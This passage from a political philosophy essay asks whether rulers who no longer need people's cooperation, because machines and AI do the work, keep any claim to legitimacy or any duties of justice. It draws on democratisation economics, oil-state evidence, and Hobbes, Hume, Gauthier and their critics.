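If he meant authorising consent, he would be wrong. People can decline to authorise a ruler no matter how many machines the ruler owns, and people who have authorised a government can end its right to rule in any way their agreement allows, such as by voting it out. If machines keep rulers in office after they lose an election, those rulers hold power without authorisation.

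Borretti raises the possibility that liberal democracies could survive "despite not needing their voters", though he thinks the arrangement would be fragile. He may well be right, but while it lasted, such a government would keep its right to rule, as the island's authorised ruler with the machines does.

### When automation makes revolt more likely

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) reaches a similarly gloomy forecast using an economic model of a society divided into workers and owners of capital. Some workers get the chance to revolt. A revolt succeeds if enough of them join, but each has only a rough idea of how many that is. A worker who joins gives up her wage and gains only if the revolt succeeds. Joining is therefore more attractive when wages are low, and also when more income goes to capital, since that increases the gain from a successful revolt.

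If the state does nothing to prevent a revolt, the regime's chance of surviving is labour's share of national income divided by capital's share, then by a number for the strength of the threat. Suppose that number is 3. If workers receive 60% of income, the regime has a 50% chance of surviving. If automation cuts their share to 40%, the chance falls to about 22%.

A state that acts for the owners can limit automation, share some of the income with workers, or repress them. Sharing becomes more expensive as automation advances because workers need more compensation, while repression in the model costs a fixed proportion of output. As capital accumulates, the state therefore ends up repressing workers, sometimes after a period of sharing, unless the threat of revolt is so weak that a little sharing is enough to contain it.

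Owners may also turn against an existing democracy. In one of the paper's illustrations, repression costs 65% of output and leaves a 5% chance that a revolt succeeds. With those figures, and enough capital, owners would prefer a coup to a democracy that taxed them at more than about two-thirds. If repression cost only 30% of output, that threshold would fall to about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their model omits the possibility that AI will make repression cheaper.

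Every step here is causal. The model assumes that the state serves the owners, and does not address whether the state has a right to rule or the workers a right to revolt. The ruler it describes still needs other people. The paper justifies the fixed cost of repression by the need for security forces "trained and willing" to suppress protests, and those forces could become unwilling.

Borretti expects automation to make ordinary people powerless, whereas in the model it makes them more likely to revolt successfully, and the state represses them because they are still dangerous. Both could be right about different periods, if people first lose their wages and only later lose any chance of a successful revolt. But evidence that automation causes unrest would support the model without showing that people had become powerless.

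### How strong is the forecast?

There is good evidence that no ruler today could do without the people who staff armies, police forces and ministries. The claim about the future is a forecast that rulers will no longer depend on these people if AI can do their work, if governments deploy it widely enough to replace them, and if it obeys the ruler.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all the dangers it described required AI much more capable than any that existed then, and that some also required its use throughout governments and armies. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about an extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving, though she would still worry about a moderate one. AI has improved very quickly since Forethought's report, so its limited abilities are now a weaker reason for doubt. Putting AI in charge of a state's essential work is a separate step, and it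 is much less advanced.

Rulers can still need people's cooperation in war even when machines do the fighting. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes an assault near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024. Aerial drones and armed ground vehicles overran Russian positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. But Ukrainian soldiers were piloting the machines, and pilots can refuse orders just as riflemen can. Severini thinks that robotic warfare is moving the source of state power from citizens to firms. If so, rulers would escape their dependence on soldiers partly by coming to depend on manufacturers.

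Civil servants' leverage also does not always protect the choices of the governed, because officials who can obstruct a tyrant can obstruct an elected government too. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, an essay about the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, observes that firing and replacing tens of thousands of officials is a huge undertaking. It warns that future leaders may be able to redirect an automated government "at the press of a button", but adds that this could let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly.

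Needing fewer people is also different from needing nobody. If the island's ruler automated the fields and the harbour, he could do without 300 workers but would still fall if the 60 guards refused to serve. If he then replaced 59 of the guards but could not run the machines without the last one, that guard alone could bring him down. Partial automation may therefore concentrate leverage over the ruler in a few people, who might use it for everyone's benefit or only for their own.

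AI could also weaken states. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) see two opposite dangers from AI with general human-level abilities. It could strengthen surveillance and control until the state becomes a "despotic Leviathan", or it could give companies and other private groups so much power that the state becomes "absent". In the second case, the state would still need other people's cooperation but would have lost it from the people who mattered most.

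*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a concentration of power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Forethought and *Gradual Disempowerment* both offer such explanations, but these are further causal claims, and courts, rival states or a divided ruling group could make them false. The forecast should therefore be taken seriously but not treated as settled. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) says more cautiously that the unusual conditions that have allowed modern democracies to persist "may not hold".

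### Two inferences that do not follow

Suppose, however, that the whole causal forecast is correct. It is tempting to draw a moral conclusion from it directly:

- Rulers no longer need people's cooperation.
- Therefore people's consent no longer matters.

The conclusion could mean that rulers no longer have a practical reason to seek consent. That might be true, although a ruler could still want it out of conscience or pride. The conclusion could also mean that rulers no longer need consent to have a right to rule, which does not follow. A burglar who learns to pick locks no longer needs the householder to open the door, but he still needs her permission to come in. If consent is the standard of legitimacy, a ruler who stops asking for it fails to meet that standard.

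A second inference looks back to the time before AI:

- Rulers used to need people's cooperation.
- Therefore people consented to their rule.

Sharp's claim that "all government is based upon consent" encourages readers to confuse rulers' need for people with those people's consent. So does any warning that AI will end government by consent, since it suggests that we have had such government until now. But the writers on AI also supply good counterexamples. Borretti mentions the serfs of the Russian Empire, who had no say in how it was run, though it plainly needed their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* recalls that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while relying on human beings throughout.

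In a milder, present-day example, Schneier and Sanders (2025) say in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that AI has already entered many parts of democratic government "largely without our notice or consent". They are using "consent" in its moral sense, since governments kept receiving taxes and labour throughout. Locke might reply that people who have consented to a government need not approve each new tool it uses. Even so, the approval would have to come from that earlier agreement, not from the fact that people kept paying their taxes.

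The second inference may also overstate how much AI would damage legitimacy. If Simmons is right that most people have never authorised the states they live under, they have no authorisation for AI to take away. AI could still remove the leverage that has helped to protect them, and that would be a serious loss even under a government that never had a right to rule.

### The missing moral premises

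Both inferences move from facts about cooperation to a conclusion about consent, so each needs a premise linking the facts to the conclusion. Of the three main candidates, the first is that legitimacy consists in people's belief that a ruler is legitimate. The second is that people have duties of justice and obedience only where each side needs the other's cooperation. The third is that rule is legitimate only if the governed can refuse it. The same two facts lead to very different conclusions depending on which premise someone adds.

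| Bridge premise | If rulers once needed cooperation | If rulers no longer need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy is belief** | Past rulers were legitimate if people believed they were, but not if people cooperated only from fear | A ruler is legitimate for as long as people believe he is, even if he no longer needs them to |
| **Duties rest on mutual need** | Rulers and subjects who needed each other could have duties to each other | The ruler has no duty of justice to seek his subjects' consent, and they have no duty to obey him |
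| **Legitimacy requires the power to refuse** | Past rulers met this condition if their subjects were really able to refuse | A ruler whom people cannot refuse is illegitimate, even if they once authorised him |

Only the second premise comes close to supporting the claim that consent no longer matters. If it were true, the ruler would have no duty to ask the islanders for their agreement, but he would also have no claim to their obedience. The third premise supports almost the opposite claim, because it implies that the islanders' inability to refuse is a reason to deny that he has a right to rule.

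None of the three premises is enough to show that people consented to their rulers in the past. People can believe that a ruler has a right to rule without having authorised him, as those who welcomed Hume's restored prince did, and duties that come from mutual need do not come from an agreement. The third premise gets closest, but it makes the power to refuse only a necessary condition of legitimate rule. Showing consent would take a fourth premise, that people who could have refused and did not thereby agreed. One difficulty with that premise is that a thousand people may be able to refuse together when none of them can safely refuse alone.

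## Whether rulers respect the rights of people they do not need

Someone can accept that a ruler's need for people gives him no right to rule and still want him to need them. Rulers have often granted rights to people whose work, taxes or military service they needed. If they did so because of that need, a ruler might ignore the rights of people he does not need, whether or not he has a right to rule them.

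Von Knebel reviewed the research on why elites ever gave up power voluntarily. Some of the explanations have little to do with whether elites needed the people they ruled. As economies grew, for example, the gap between rich and poor often narrowed and wealth became easier to move abroad, so the rich had less to fear from poor people voting for higher taxes. Other explanations do depend on need. Industrial employers came to rely on educated workers, which made public schooling more attractive to them. But von Knebel points out that the benefits of schooling took decades to arrive and were widely spread, so any one factory owner had little to gain. The evidence on revolts, armies and oil income is more detailed.

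### Votes and the threat of revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer men the vote mainly to prevent revolution. Calming people with money would have been cheaper, but they argue that nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying. The elite could stop once the danger had passed, whereas people with the vote could set taxes themselves every year.

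Some invented figures illustrate their model. Suppose that average income is 100, that 80% of people are poor and earn 50 each, and that people will hide their income if taxes go above 40%. In a democracy, the poor would set the tax at 40% and share the revenue equally among everyone, leaving each poor person with 70. If they revolted instead, they would destroy half the economy and get 62.5 each from the rest. The elite could also pay them enough to reach 70 without giving them the vote, but would do so only in years when a revolution was possible.

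The value of that offer depends on how often a revolution is possible. If people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, and a revolution is possible in 80% of years, the offer is worth about 66 a year and the poor accept it. If a revolution is possible in only 20% of years, the offer is worth about 56, and the elite has to give the poor the vote. The elite can therefore use benefits to avoid extending the vote only when the threat of revolution is frequent enough. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century while Britain got wider voting rights.

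The British reforms followed unrest. Farm labourers rioted in 1830, and the next year the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did. His aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the calmer 1850s, the House of Commons saw no need for further reform. An economic slump and riots in Hyde Park followed, and the Reform Act of 1867 then raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson dispute some historians' view that the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli was trying to win over the new voters, because he added most of them in the towns, where his party was weak, and lost the next election.

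This is good evidence about timing, but Grey's words may be weaker evidence of his motives than they seem. He had to persuade men who disliked reform, and the danger of revolution was the argument most likely to move them.

The model also assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson's own history of France fits this assumption poorly. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup the year after. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999), the same economists allow for coups by the elite and find that democracy is less likely to last in very unequal societies, where it costs the rich more. But democracy may not always cost them as much as these models assume, since later research by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that it does not uniformly reduce inequality.

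Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy. He notes that, across countries, democracy has little correlation with how heavily armed the population is. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of the theory reply that citizens do not have to be able to win, as long as repressing them would do the government serious harm. The evidence counts against the popular idea that private guns keep a government honest. It is much weaker evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, because widespread gun ownership was not why governments feared the crowds and strikers in their cases.

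### Votes and mass armies

Governments have also needed people to fight. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that because conscripts can serve without fighting hard, an elite that relies on a mass army must motivate its soldiers by offering them either money or the vote.

In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, what the elite offers soldiers depends on how much it would lose in a defeat. If it would lose little, it offers nothing. If it would lose a great deal, soldiers can trust it to keep paying them, because it will badly need them in the next war. If the loss would be moderate, the elite wants to win but would be tempted to stop paying during a long peace, so it has to give soldiers the vote. They think this explains why Prussia, which was surrounded by possible invaders, freed its serfs and later insured its workers without giving them much power, while Britain,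 protected by the sea, became a democracy.

Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the same contrast between Germany and Britain to the strength of the German labour movement. Both explanations fit the contrast, so we cannot tell from it which is right.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the connection with data going back to 1817. Their sample covered 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and governments extended the vote to more men 47 times. In a typical year without conscription, the probability of an extension was about 1.5%, whether or not the country was at war. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Only the 11.9% figure differs from the others by more than chance could easily explain.

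Ingesson and colleagues then asked whether governments extended the vote to reward soldiers for the risk or because they feared them. If fear were the reason, governments should have made many kinds of democratic reforms, especially just after a war, when armed men were coming home. They found no such pattern, so reward seems the better explanation. The effect may still be less certain than it appears from the figures, because 47 extensions is a small sample. The vote also does not always bring much power. All German men over 25 could vote in national elections from 1871, but Prussia's elite kept control of the government until the end of the First World War.

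Rulers needed mass armies for only a fairly brief period. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, since soldiers had to live largely off the land they marched through. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, and shrank after about 1970, as guided missiles made large numbers of soldiers less useful. Von Knebel cites this study as evidence that military service brought political rights, but it tests what determined the size of armies.

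Governments on the whole did not take the vote back from men once they needed fewer soldiers, even though the need for soldiers may have been why they granted it. Von Knebel notes that more people now live in democracies than ever before, although many democracies have been weakening recently. Governments may have kept the vote in place because they still needed workers and taxpayers. According to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment made up just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in Britain. The vote may also have lasted because a right is harder to remove once people have organised parties around it and come to regard it as theirs. Both explanations may be true, and we cannot distinguish between them by looking at what happened when armies shrank.

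### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are a better test, because a government that sells oil depends less on its people's taxes. Many political scientists think this is why so many of them are dictatorships.

Haber and Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that comparing oil states with other states may mislead, since the two groups differ in many ways besides oil. So they followed countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800, to see whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such tendency, and some of their results suggested the reverse.

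In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in the developing world, so oil did little to reduce governments' dependence on taxpayers. Governments then nationalised the industry. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 worth per person, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500 worth.

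Haber and Menaldo also observed that most of the resource-rich countries they studied became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that this shows little without a comparison group, and that countries without oil moved much further towards democracy. Lall used a different method for gaps in the data and also found that oil held back democracy only after the nationalisations.

If oil income protects dictators, losing it should make them more vulnerable. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) looked at 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, protests increased and elections became more competitive. The countries were still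 much less democratic than those without oil. Some other event might have coincided with the peaks, but the timing fits the theory well.

There is fairly strong evidence that dictators are less likely to give way when they do not need their people's taxes. However, oil also gives a ruler money to spend on public services and on keeping the army loyal. He still needs soldiers, so we cannot learn from oil states what a ruler who needed nobody would do. These studies also do not show that existing democracies collapse when the government stops needing taxpayers. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one.

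### Rights for people with little leverage

If rulers respected only the rights of people they needed, women's suffrage would be hard to explain unless rulers had come to need women in some new way. Ticchi and Vindigni point to the world wars, when women replaced men in the factories. Ingesson and colleagues also say women's war work was the main reason Britain gave some women the vote in 1918. But the 1918 law covered only women over 30 who met a property test, and many of the women who had made artillery shells were too young to qualify. Women's work had also been indispensable for centuries without winning them the vote.

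Acemoglu and Robinson credit women's suffrage mostly to changing attitudes. Suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they never seriously threatened to bring down the state. The economists add that letting women vote was unlikely to cost the rich much money. This suggests moral argument can win rights for people without leverage, at least when those in power have little to lose.

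Children have still less leverage, since they cannot vote and rarely strike. Yet every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified a convention on their rights. California's prisoners could not vote either, and the state did not need their support. But in 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to reduce its prison population, because overcrowding was depriving inmates of proper medical care, and by 2015 the state had complied.

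Disabled people have sometimes had considerable political influence. In 1977, for example, American activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco to demand that the government enforce a law against discrimination. Disabled people have also suffered under governments that decided they were of no use. Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 patients in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941, and its propaganda described disabled people as a burden on the nation. Hitler halted the gassings after relatives and clergy protested, though doctors went on killing patients by starvation and drugs. He had nothing to fear from the patients, but he wanted churchgoers to stay loyal during the war.

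These cases disprove the claim that rulers respect only the rights of people they need. Law, habit and concern for others can all protect people who have no leverage of their own. But their defenders often have leverage. Children have parents who vote, and a court depends on officials who will carry out its orders. If a government needed nobody, the defenders would lose their leverage too, and we can't learn from these cases how well conscience alone would protect people.

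### Why the origins of democracy do not settle its justification

If the bargaining theories are entirely right, rulers accepted democracy only because they needed people. Someone might then conclude that democracy will no longer be justified once rulers stop needing people.

In ordinary cases, what caused people to adopt an institution can differ from what justifies keeping it, but the argument assumes they are the same. A factory owner may install fire exits only because his insurer insists on them. If the insurer goes bankrupt, he loses that motive, but the workers still need the exits to escape a fire. Grey supported reform because he feared revolution, but a worker who wanted the vote could say that he had to live under the laws Parliament made, which was true whether or not anyone was rioting.

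A more careful version of the argument is that we may believe in the justice of democracy only because elites once found it useful to teach us to. Discovering this would give us good reason to re-examine our arguments for democracy, but it would not show that they fail. The same suspicion applies to democracy's rivals, since elites have also found it useful to teach people that kings rule by divine right.

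Origins do matter if the original reason was a moral one. Suppose that men deserved the vote because the state could send them to die. Then the end of conscription would remove that reason, as the argument implies. But if it were the only reason, women would have had no claim to the vote, and neither would men who were unfit for service, which few people who believe in democracy would accept.

Others defend democracy by its results. Von Knebel cites research finding that national income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. He also suggests that democracies have been better than dictatorships at using information, and that AI could end this advantage. If it did, people who valued democracy only for its efficiency would have less reason to support it, but because its results had changed, not because of how it began. People also want democracy to stop governments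 from abusing them, and this result becomes more important when they can no longer protect themselves by going on strike.

### What could replace leverage

Leverage has made governments more likely to grant rights, and its absence in the oil states has helped dictators avoid granting them. People who lost their leverage would still have their rights, but they would need another safeguard for them.

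Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that if AI ended the mutual dependence between elites and everyone else, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. He recommends changes to political institutions and competition policy strong enough to stop a few companies from controlling most of the economy. Elites might not all try to undo reforms, and those who tried might fail, but the incentive is a good reason not to rely on their goodwill.

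Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests a way to prepare: poor people use a brief period of strength to gain a vote that goes on protecting them afterwards. That works only if the elite cannot take the vote back, and a ruler with an army of machines might ignore an election. People would therefore need some control over the machines as well. On the island, for example, the machines could be built to stop working unless an elected council renewed their authorisation every year, and the ruler could be given no way to override this. The islanders would do well to insist on this while the ruler still needs 360 of them, because he will have much less reason to agree once the machines are running.

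## Whether duties of justice and obedience rest on mutual need

One tradition in philosophy holds that we have duties of justice only towards people whom we need or have reason to fear. On this view, a ruler who no longer depended on his subjects because he had machines could lose his duties to them. Most people would disagree and say that someone who loses her leverage still has her rights. A separate theory of the duty to obey, based on fairness, connects it with the burdens that subjects share, so they might have less of a duty if machines took over those burdens.

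### Hobbes on equality and fear

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes begins with the premise that people are about equally dangerous, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. Unlike Locke's natural equality, which is moral, this is an equality of strength, so a new weapon could end it.

Hobbes argues that this equality leads to war. Two people who want the same thing both have some hope of getting it, so they become enemies, and since anyone might attack, it is safest to attack first. Where no common power keeps people in awe, nothing is unjust, and everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". Hobbes uses "right" to mean only a liberty, so people do no wrong by taking what they want. Each of them has reason to give up this liberty if the others will too, because otherwise nobody will be safe for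 long.

A person whom nobody could hurt would not have that reason. Hobbes accepts this in a later chapter, where he explains God's right to rule. If any man had irresistible power, he says, there would be no reason why he should not rule everyone else as he saw fit. A ruler with unbeatable machines would come closer to this than any king Hobbes knew of. But this right seems to be only the liberty everyone has in a state of war. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that every obligation arises from some act of the person who has it. The islanders would therefore have no duty to obey the ruler until they promised to.

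Hobbes thinks such a promise is easy to get, because promises made out of fear are binding. One of his examples in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts* is a prisoner of war who agrees to pay a ransom. The prisoner gets his life and the captor gets money, so the agreement is a contract like any other. Hobbes adds in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* that if fear made promises void, nobody would have to obey any government, since people set up governments out of fear of one another.

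This argument conflates two kinds of fear. Locke's objection to extorted promises applies only when the person who receives the promise created the danger that prompted it. A patient who hires a doctor because she fears a disease must pay him, but she would owe him nothing if he had poisoned her and then offered to sell her the antidote.

Even Hobbes held that victory alone gives a conqueror no right to rule. The right comes from the defeated people's promise to obey, which binds them only if the conqueror trusts them with their physical freedom. Captives in chains "have no obligation at all" and may justly break out and kill their master. On this view, the islanders would owe the ruler nothing if his machines shut them in a camp, but if he let them live at home in return for a promise of obedience, they would have to keep that promise.

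Hobbes's conqueror spares the defeated in return for the use of their labour. A ruler who needed nobody would have less reason to offer that bargain. He might still spare people whose labour was useless to him, but only as a gift, which they could not claim as their due. Hobbes says that under a contract a person earns what he is due "by vertue of my own power, and the Contractors need", whereas a gift depends on the giver's kindness.

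### Obedience in return for protection

Hobbes also says that subjects' duty to obey a sovereign lasts "as long, and no longer," as he can protect them. This duty depends on the subjects' need for the ruler, even if he doesn't need them. Machines that made him better at protecting the islanders would therefore support their duty to obey. If an invader destroyed the machines, the duty would end, and the islanders could look for protection elsewhere.

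It is less clear whether people must obey a ruler who can protect them but chooses not to. Hobbes's rule refers only to the ruler's power to protect. But he also writes that "the end of obedience is protection", and an islander whom the ruler leaves to be robbed gets nothing in return for obeying. Hobbes's reasoning seems to release her from obedience, though his rule as written does not quite do so.

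Machines would also reduce what the ruler could demand. Hobbes says a subject may refuse a dangerous or dishonourable task unless refusing "frustrates the end for which the sovereignty was ordained". A man ordered to fight may often send a capable substitute, unless he has enlisted or the country's defence needs everyone who can bear arms. If machines defended the island, an islander who had never enlisted could refuse to fight without endangering anyone.

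If a Hobbesian ruler stopped needing his subjects, he would lose a motive for treating them well, but his own duties would hardly change. Hobbes thinks a sovereign cannot treat his subjects unjustly, because each of them has authorised everything he does. When King David had Uriah killed, Hobbes says, he wronged God but not Uriah.

### Hume's creatures who cannot resist

Hume thinks that powerful people have duties of justice, but he makes those duties depend on usefulness. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he says that the rules of justice, which for him are mainly about property and promises, get all their authority from the good they do.

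Hume supports this by imagining situations in which rules of justice would do no good. If nature gave everyone more than they could ever want, nobody would need property. If people cared about their neighbours as much as about themselves, they would not need to bind one another with promises. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them, whoever owned it before. He concludes that anything that makes justice completely useless also suspends the duty to be just.

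He then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us "feel the effects of their resentment". The "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but we would have no duties of justice to them. They could own nothing that we wanted, and "our compassion and kindness" would be the only limit on what we did to them.

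Islanders who faced an invincible army of machines would be in much the same position. But Hume's test is whether the weak can hurt the strong, which they can do in more than one way. Farm workers who could stop the harvest could make a ruler feel their resentment, and so could people who did no work but knew how to sabotage the machines. Hume's description fits only people whom a ruler neither needs nor fears. Such people could still hurt one another, so they would have duties of justice to each other, but the ruler would have no such duties to them.

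He would still have a duty to treat them gently, so it would be wrong to starve them or beat them for amusement. But if he wanted a family's house for its view and moved them to another just as comfortable, he would have met that duty, and the family could not complain that he had taken something of theirs.

Hume says we are plainly in this position towards animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests the Europeans were mistaken. On Hume's theory, though, their mistake about justice was to underestimate how well the Indians could resist. That is a poor explanation of why the conquest was unjust, because it implies that if the Indians had really been helpless, taking their land could have been cruel but not unjust.

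Hume's last example is women. He says that men acting together are strong enough to keep women in slavery, but that women can usually charm individual men into breaking the alliance. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thinks women were the reason he added equality of power, which his earlier *Treatise* had not mentioned, to the conditions for justice. She objects that people can have rights under rules they had no part in making, as children do. She suggests, charitably, that Hume means only that the weak cannot rely on the rules of the strong to protect them. This reading would make his point a causal warning, much like the recent ones about AI, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement that we would not, "properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards the creatures.

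Hume's argument also changes between the first cases and the last. Rules of property would be useless to everyone if everyone had more than enough of everything. But if some people were helpless, the rules would be useless only to the strong, and the helpless would have more use for them than anyone. Hume says justice rests on its usefulness to the public. He can call it useless in the last case only by leaving the weak out of the public, and the only reason he gives for doing so is that they are weak.

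### Gauthier's bargain

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier developed the most thorough modern theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Taylor (2014), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, explains that Gauthier assumes ordinary morality has failed and tries to replace it with limits on the pursuit of self-interest that rational people would accept if everyone did better as a result.

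Suppose the island's ruler could produce 10 tonnes of grain a year without the islanders, they could produce 10 without him, and together they could produce 100. Cooperation adds 80 tonnes. Gauthier's rule divides the gain so that the largest proportional concession by either side is as small as possible. In this simple case, each side gets half the gain, 40 tonnes, and ends up with 50. Each has a reason to keep the agreement, because a party with a reputation for cheating will lose its partners.

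The ruler then buys machines that produce 100 tonnes without any help. The islanders can still grow 10. Together the two sides would produce no more than the 110 tonnes they can produce separately, so they have nothing to bargain over. If seizing the islanders' 10 tonnes used up one tonne, the ruler would gain nine. Gauthier accepts that when people are very unequal, one side may do best by coercing the other, and that under his theory it then has no reason to stop.

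Economists might reply that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. If the ruler had only a few machines, he could use them for the work they did best and pay the islanders to do the rest. But this would protect the islanders only while he gained more by trading with them than by robbing them or building another machine.

People who cannot bargain are worse off under Gauthier's theory than under Hume's. Taylor notes that for Gauthier justice covers the whole of morality, so his theory has no separate duty of humanity to protect them. The ruler might be fond of the islanders, but he would not owe them even gentle treatment.

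### The objection that these theories abandon the vulnerable

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that Hume's conclusion gets justice backwards. We normally think justice matters most where power is very unequal. A merchant cheated by another merchant can take his business elsewhere, but a slave has only the claim that slavery is unjust.

Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, proposed that people's basic rights depend on traits such as the capacity to suffer or make plans, not on whether they can help or harm anyone. He also pointed out that a person's ability to contribute depends on how society organises its work. A man who cannot read may be a useful farmhand but have nothing to offer an economy of office work, so the choice between those economies can be just or unjust to him. The same argument applies to the island, where the ruler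 himself made the islanders' work useless by buying the machines, and it would be strange if that freed him from his duties to them.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to theories that treat society as a bargain for mutual advantage among rough equals. Such theories leave out people with severe disabilities, or deal with them only after everyone else has settled the rules. Everyone is helpless in infancy, and many people become so again in old age. Nussbaum holds that people are entitled to the basic conditions of a decent life because of their human dignity, regardless of what they can offer in return.

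Gauthier could reply that these objections rely on the moral beliefs he had set aside. He wanted to know what reasons a person with no moral sympathies would have for treating others well, and he may have been right that such a person sometimes has none. But that would show only that a selfish ruler has no reason to respect the islanders' rights, not that the islanders have no rights. If our moral beliefs do count as evidence, few are more secure than the belief that enslaving helpless people is unjust.

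Taylor also rejects the accounts of Hobbes, Hume and Rawls, partly because of whom they exclude. She bases justice on solidarity, by which she means a shared interest, identification with a group, empathy and mutual trust. Her account doesn't require people to be equally strong, but it raises the question of whether a ruler who felt no solidarity with the islanders would still have duties of justice to them because they felt solidarity with one another.

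### When justice applies

Philosophers call the conditions that give rise to questions of justice the "circumstances of justice", a phrase from the American philosopher John Rawls. His list includes moderate scarcity and a rough similarity of strength, so that no one person can dominate the rest. If a ruler had an army of machines, that last condition would not hold.

Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, argues that people confuse three things: the conditions in which people need rules of justice, those in which such rules will emerge, and those in which the standard of justice applies. He mainly wants to show that justice could apply even among morally perfect people, but the distinction also helps in thinking about powerless people.

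When someone says that people need rules of justice, Estlund asks which people. The strongest may be better off without any, because they can win fights and put up with the disorder. Perhaps rules will emerge only if they benefit everyone, including the strongest. If so, we could predict which rules will emerge, but others might still be just if people adopted them. Even if the ruler would never agree to let the islanders keep their fields, it might still be unjust for him to take them.

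According to Estlund, justice applies wherever people's interests or judgments conflict and they have to find some way forward. In his example, several people each have a dying parent, but there is only one dose of the medicine. None of them is being wicked, and their strength is irrelevant, but there is still a question about who should get the dose. A similar question arises if the ruler and the islanders want the same field.

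Estlund also describes three ways people can come to follow a standard of justice. They may face penalties for breaking it, they may follow it because others do, or they may simply be motivated to follow it. Nobody could penalise a ruler with unbeatable machines, and he would not need the islanders to show restraint in return, but he could still be just if he wanted to be.

Standards can also outlast whatever established them. Estlund says that many different systems of property could be just, and that a society's rules or conventions may settle on one. If the rules later lapse, people who ignore that system may be acting unjustly, at least for a time. So the boundaries that the islanders and their ruler settled while they needed each other could still determine what counts as theft after he stopped needing them.

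Estlund shows that facts about when the strong will agree to rules cannot settle whether justice must benefit everyone. He believes that it need not, but says that he will not argue for this here, and a follower of Gauthier would deny it. Without those facts to support it, the mutual-advantage view needs another defence, and Barry's objection is a strong reason to doubt that it has one.

### Fair play and the sea wall

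The principle of fair play also gives cooperation moral importance, but it does not exclude the weak from justice. H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955, writing that people who restrict their liberty for a joint enterprise "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". Rawls later called the resulting duty the "duty of fair play".

Suppose a village of 100 households lies behind a sea wall that needs 1,000 days of work a year, and each household gives 10. If one household stays at home, the others can keep the village protected by each working about 50 minutes more over the year. The refusal does so little damage that it is hard to fault on its consequences alone. On the fair-play view, the household wrongs its neighbours by enjoying the wall's protection while leaving all the work to them.

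Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, objected that this principle would let people put us in their debt by giving us things we never asked for. In his example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, your neighbours set up a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to run it. You have enjoyed some of the programmes, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick thought that you surely do not have to give up your day when it comes.

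The political theorist George Klosko replies that entertainment is not important enough to create such a duty. He requires that the good be worth the effort to the people who receive it, that they could hardly live well without it, and that its benefits and burdens be fairly shared. The sea wall meets all three conditions, since it keeps people from drowning, which is well worth ten days' work, and every household gives the same.

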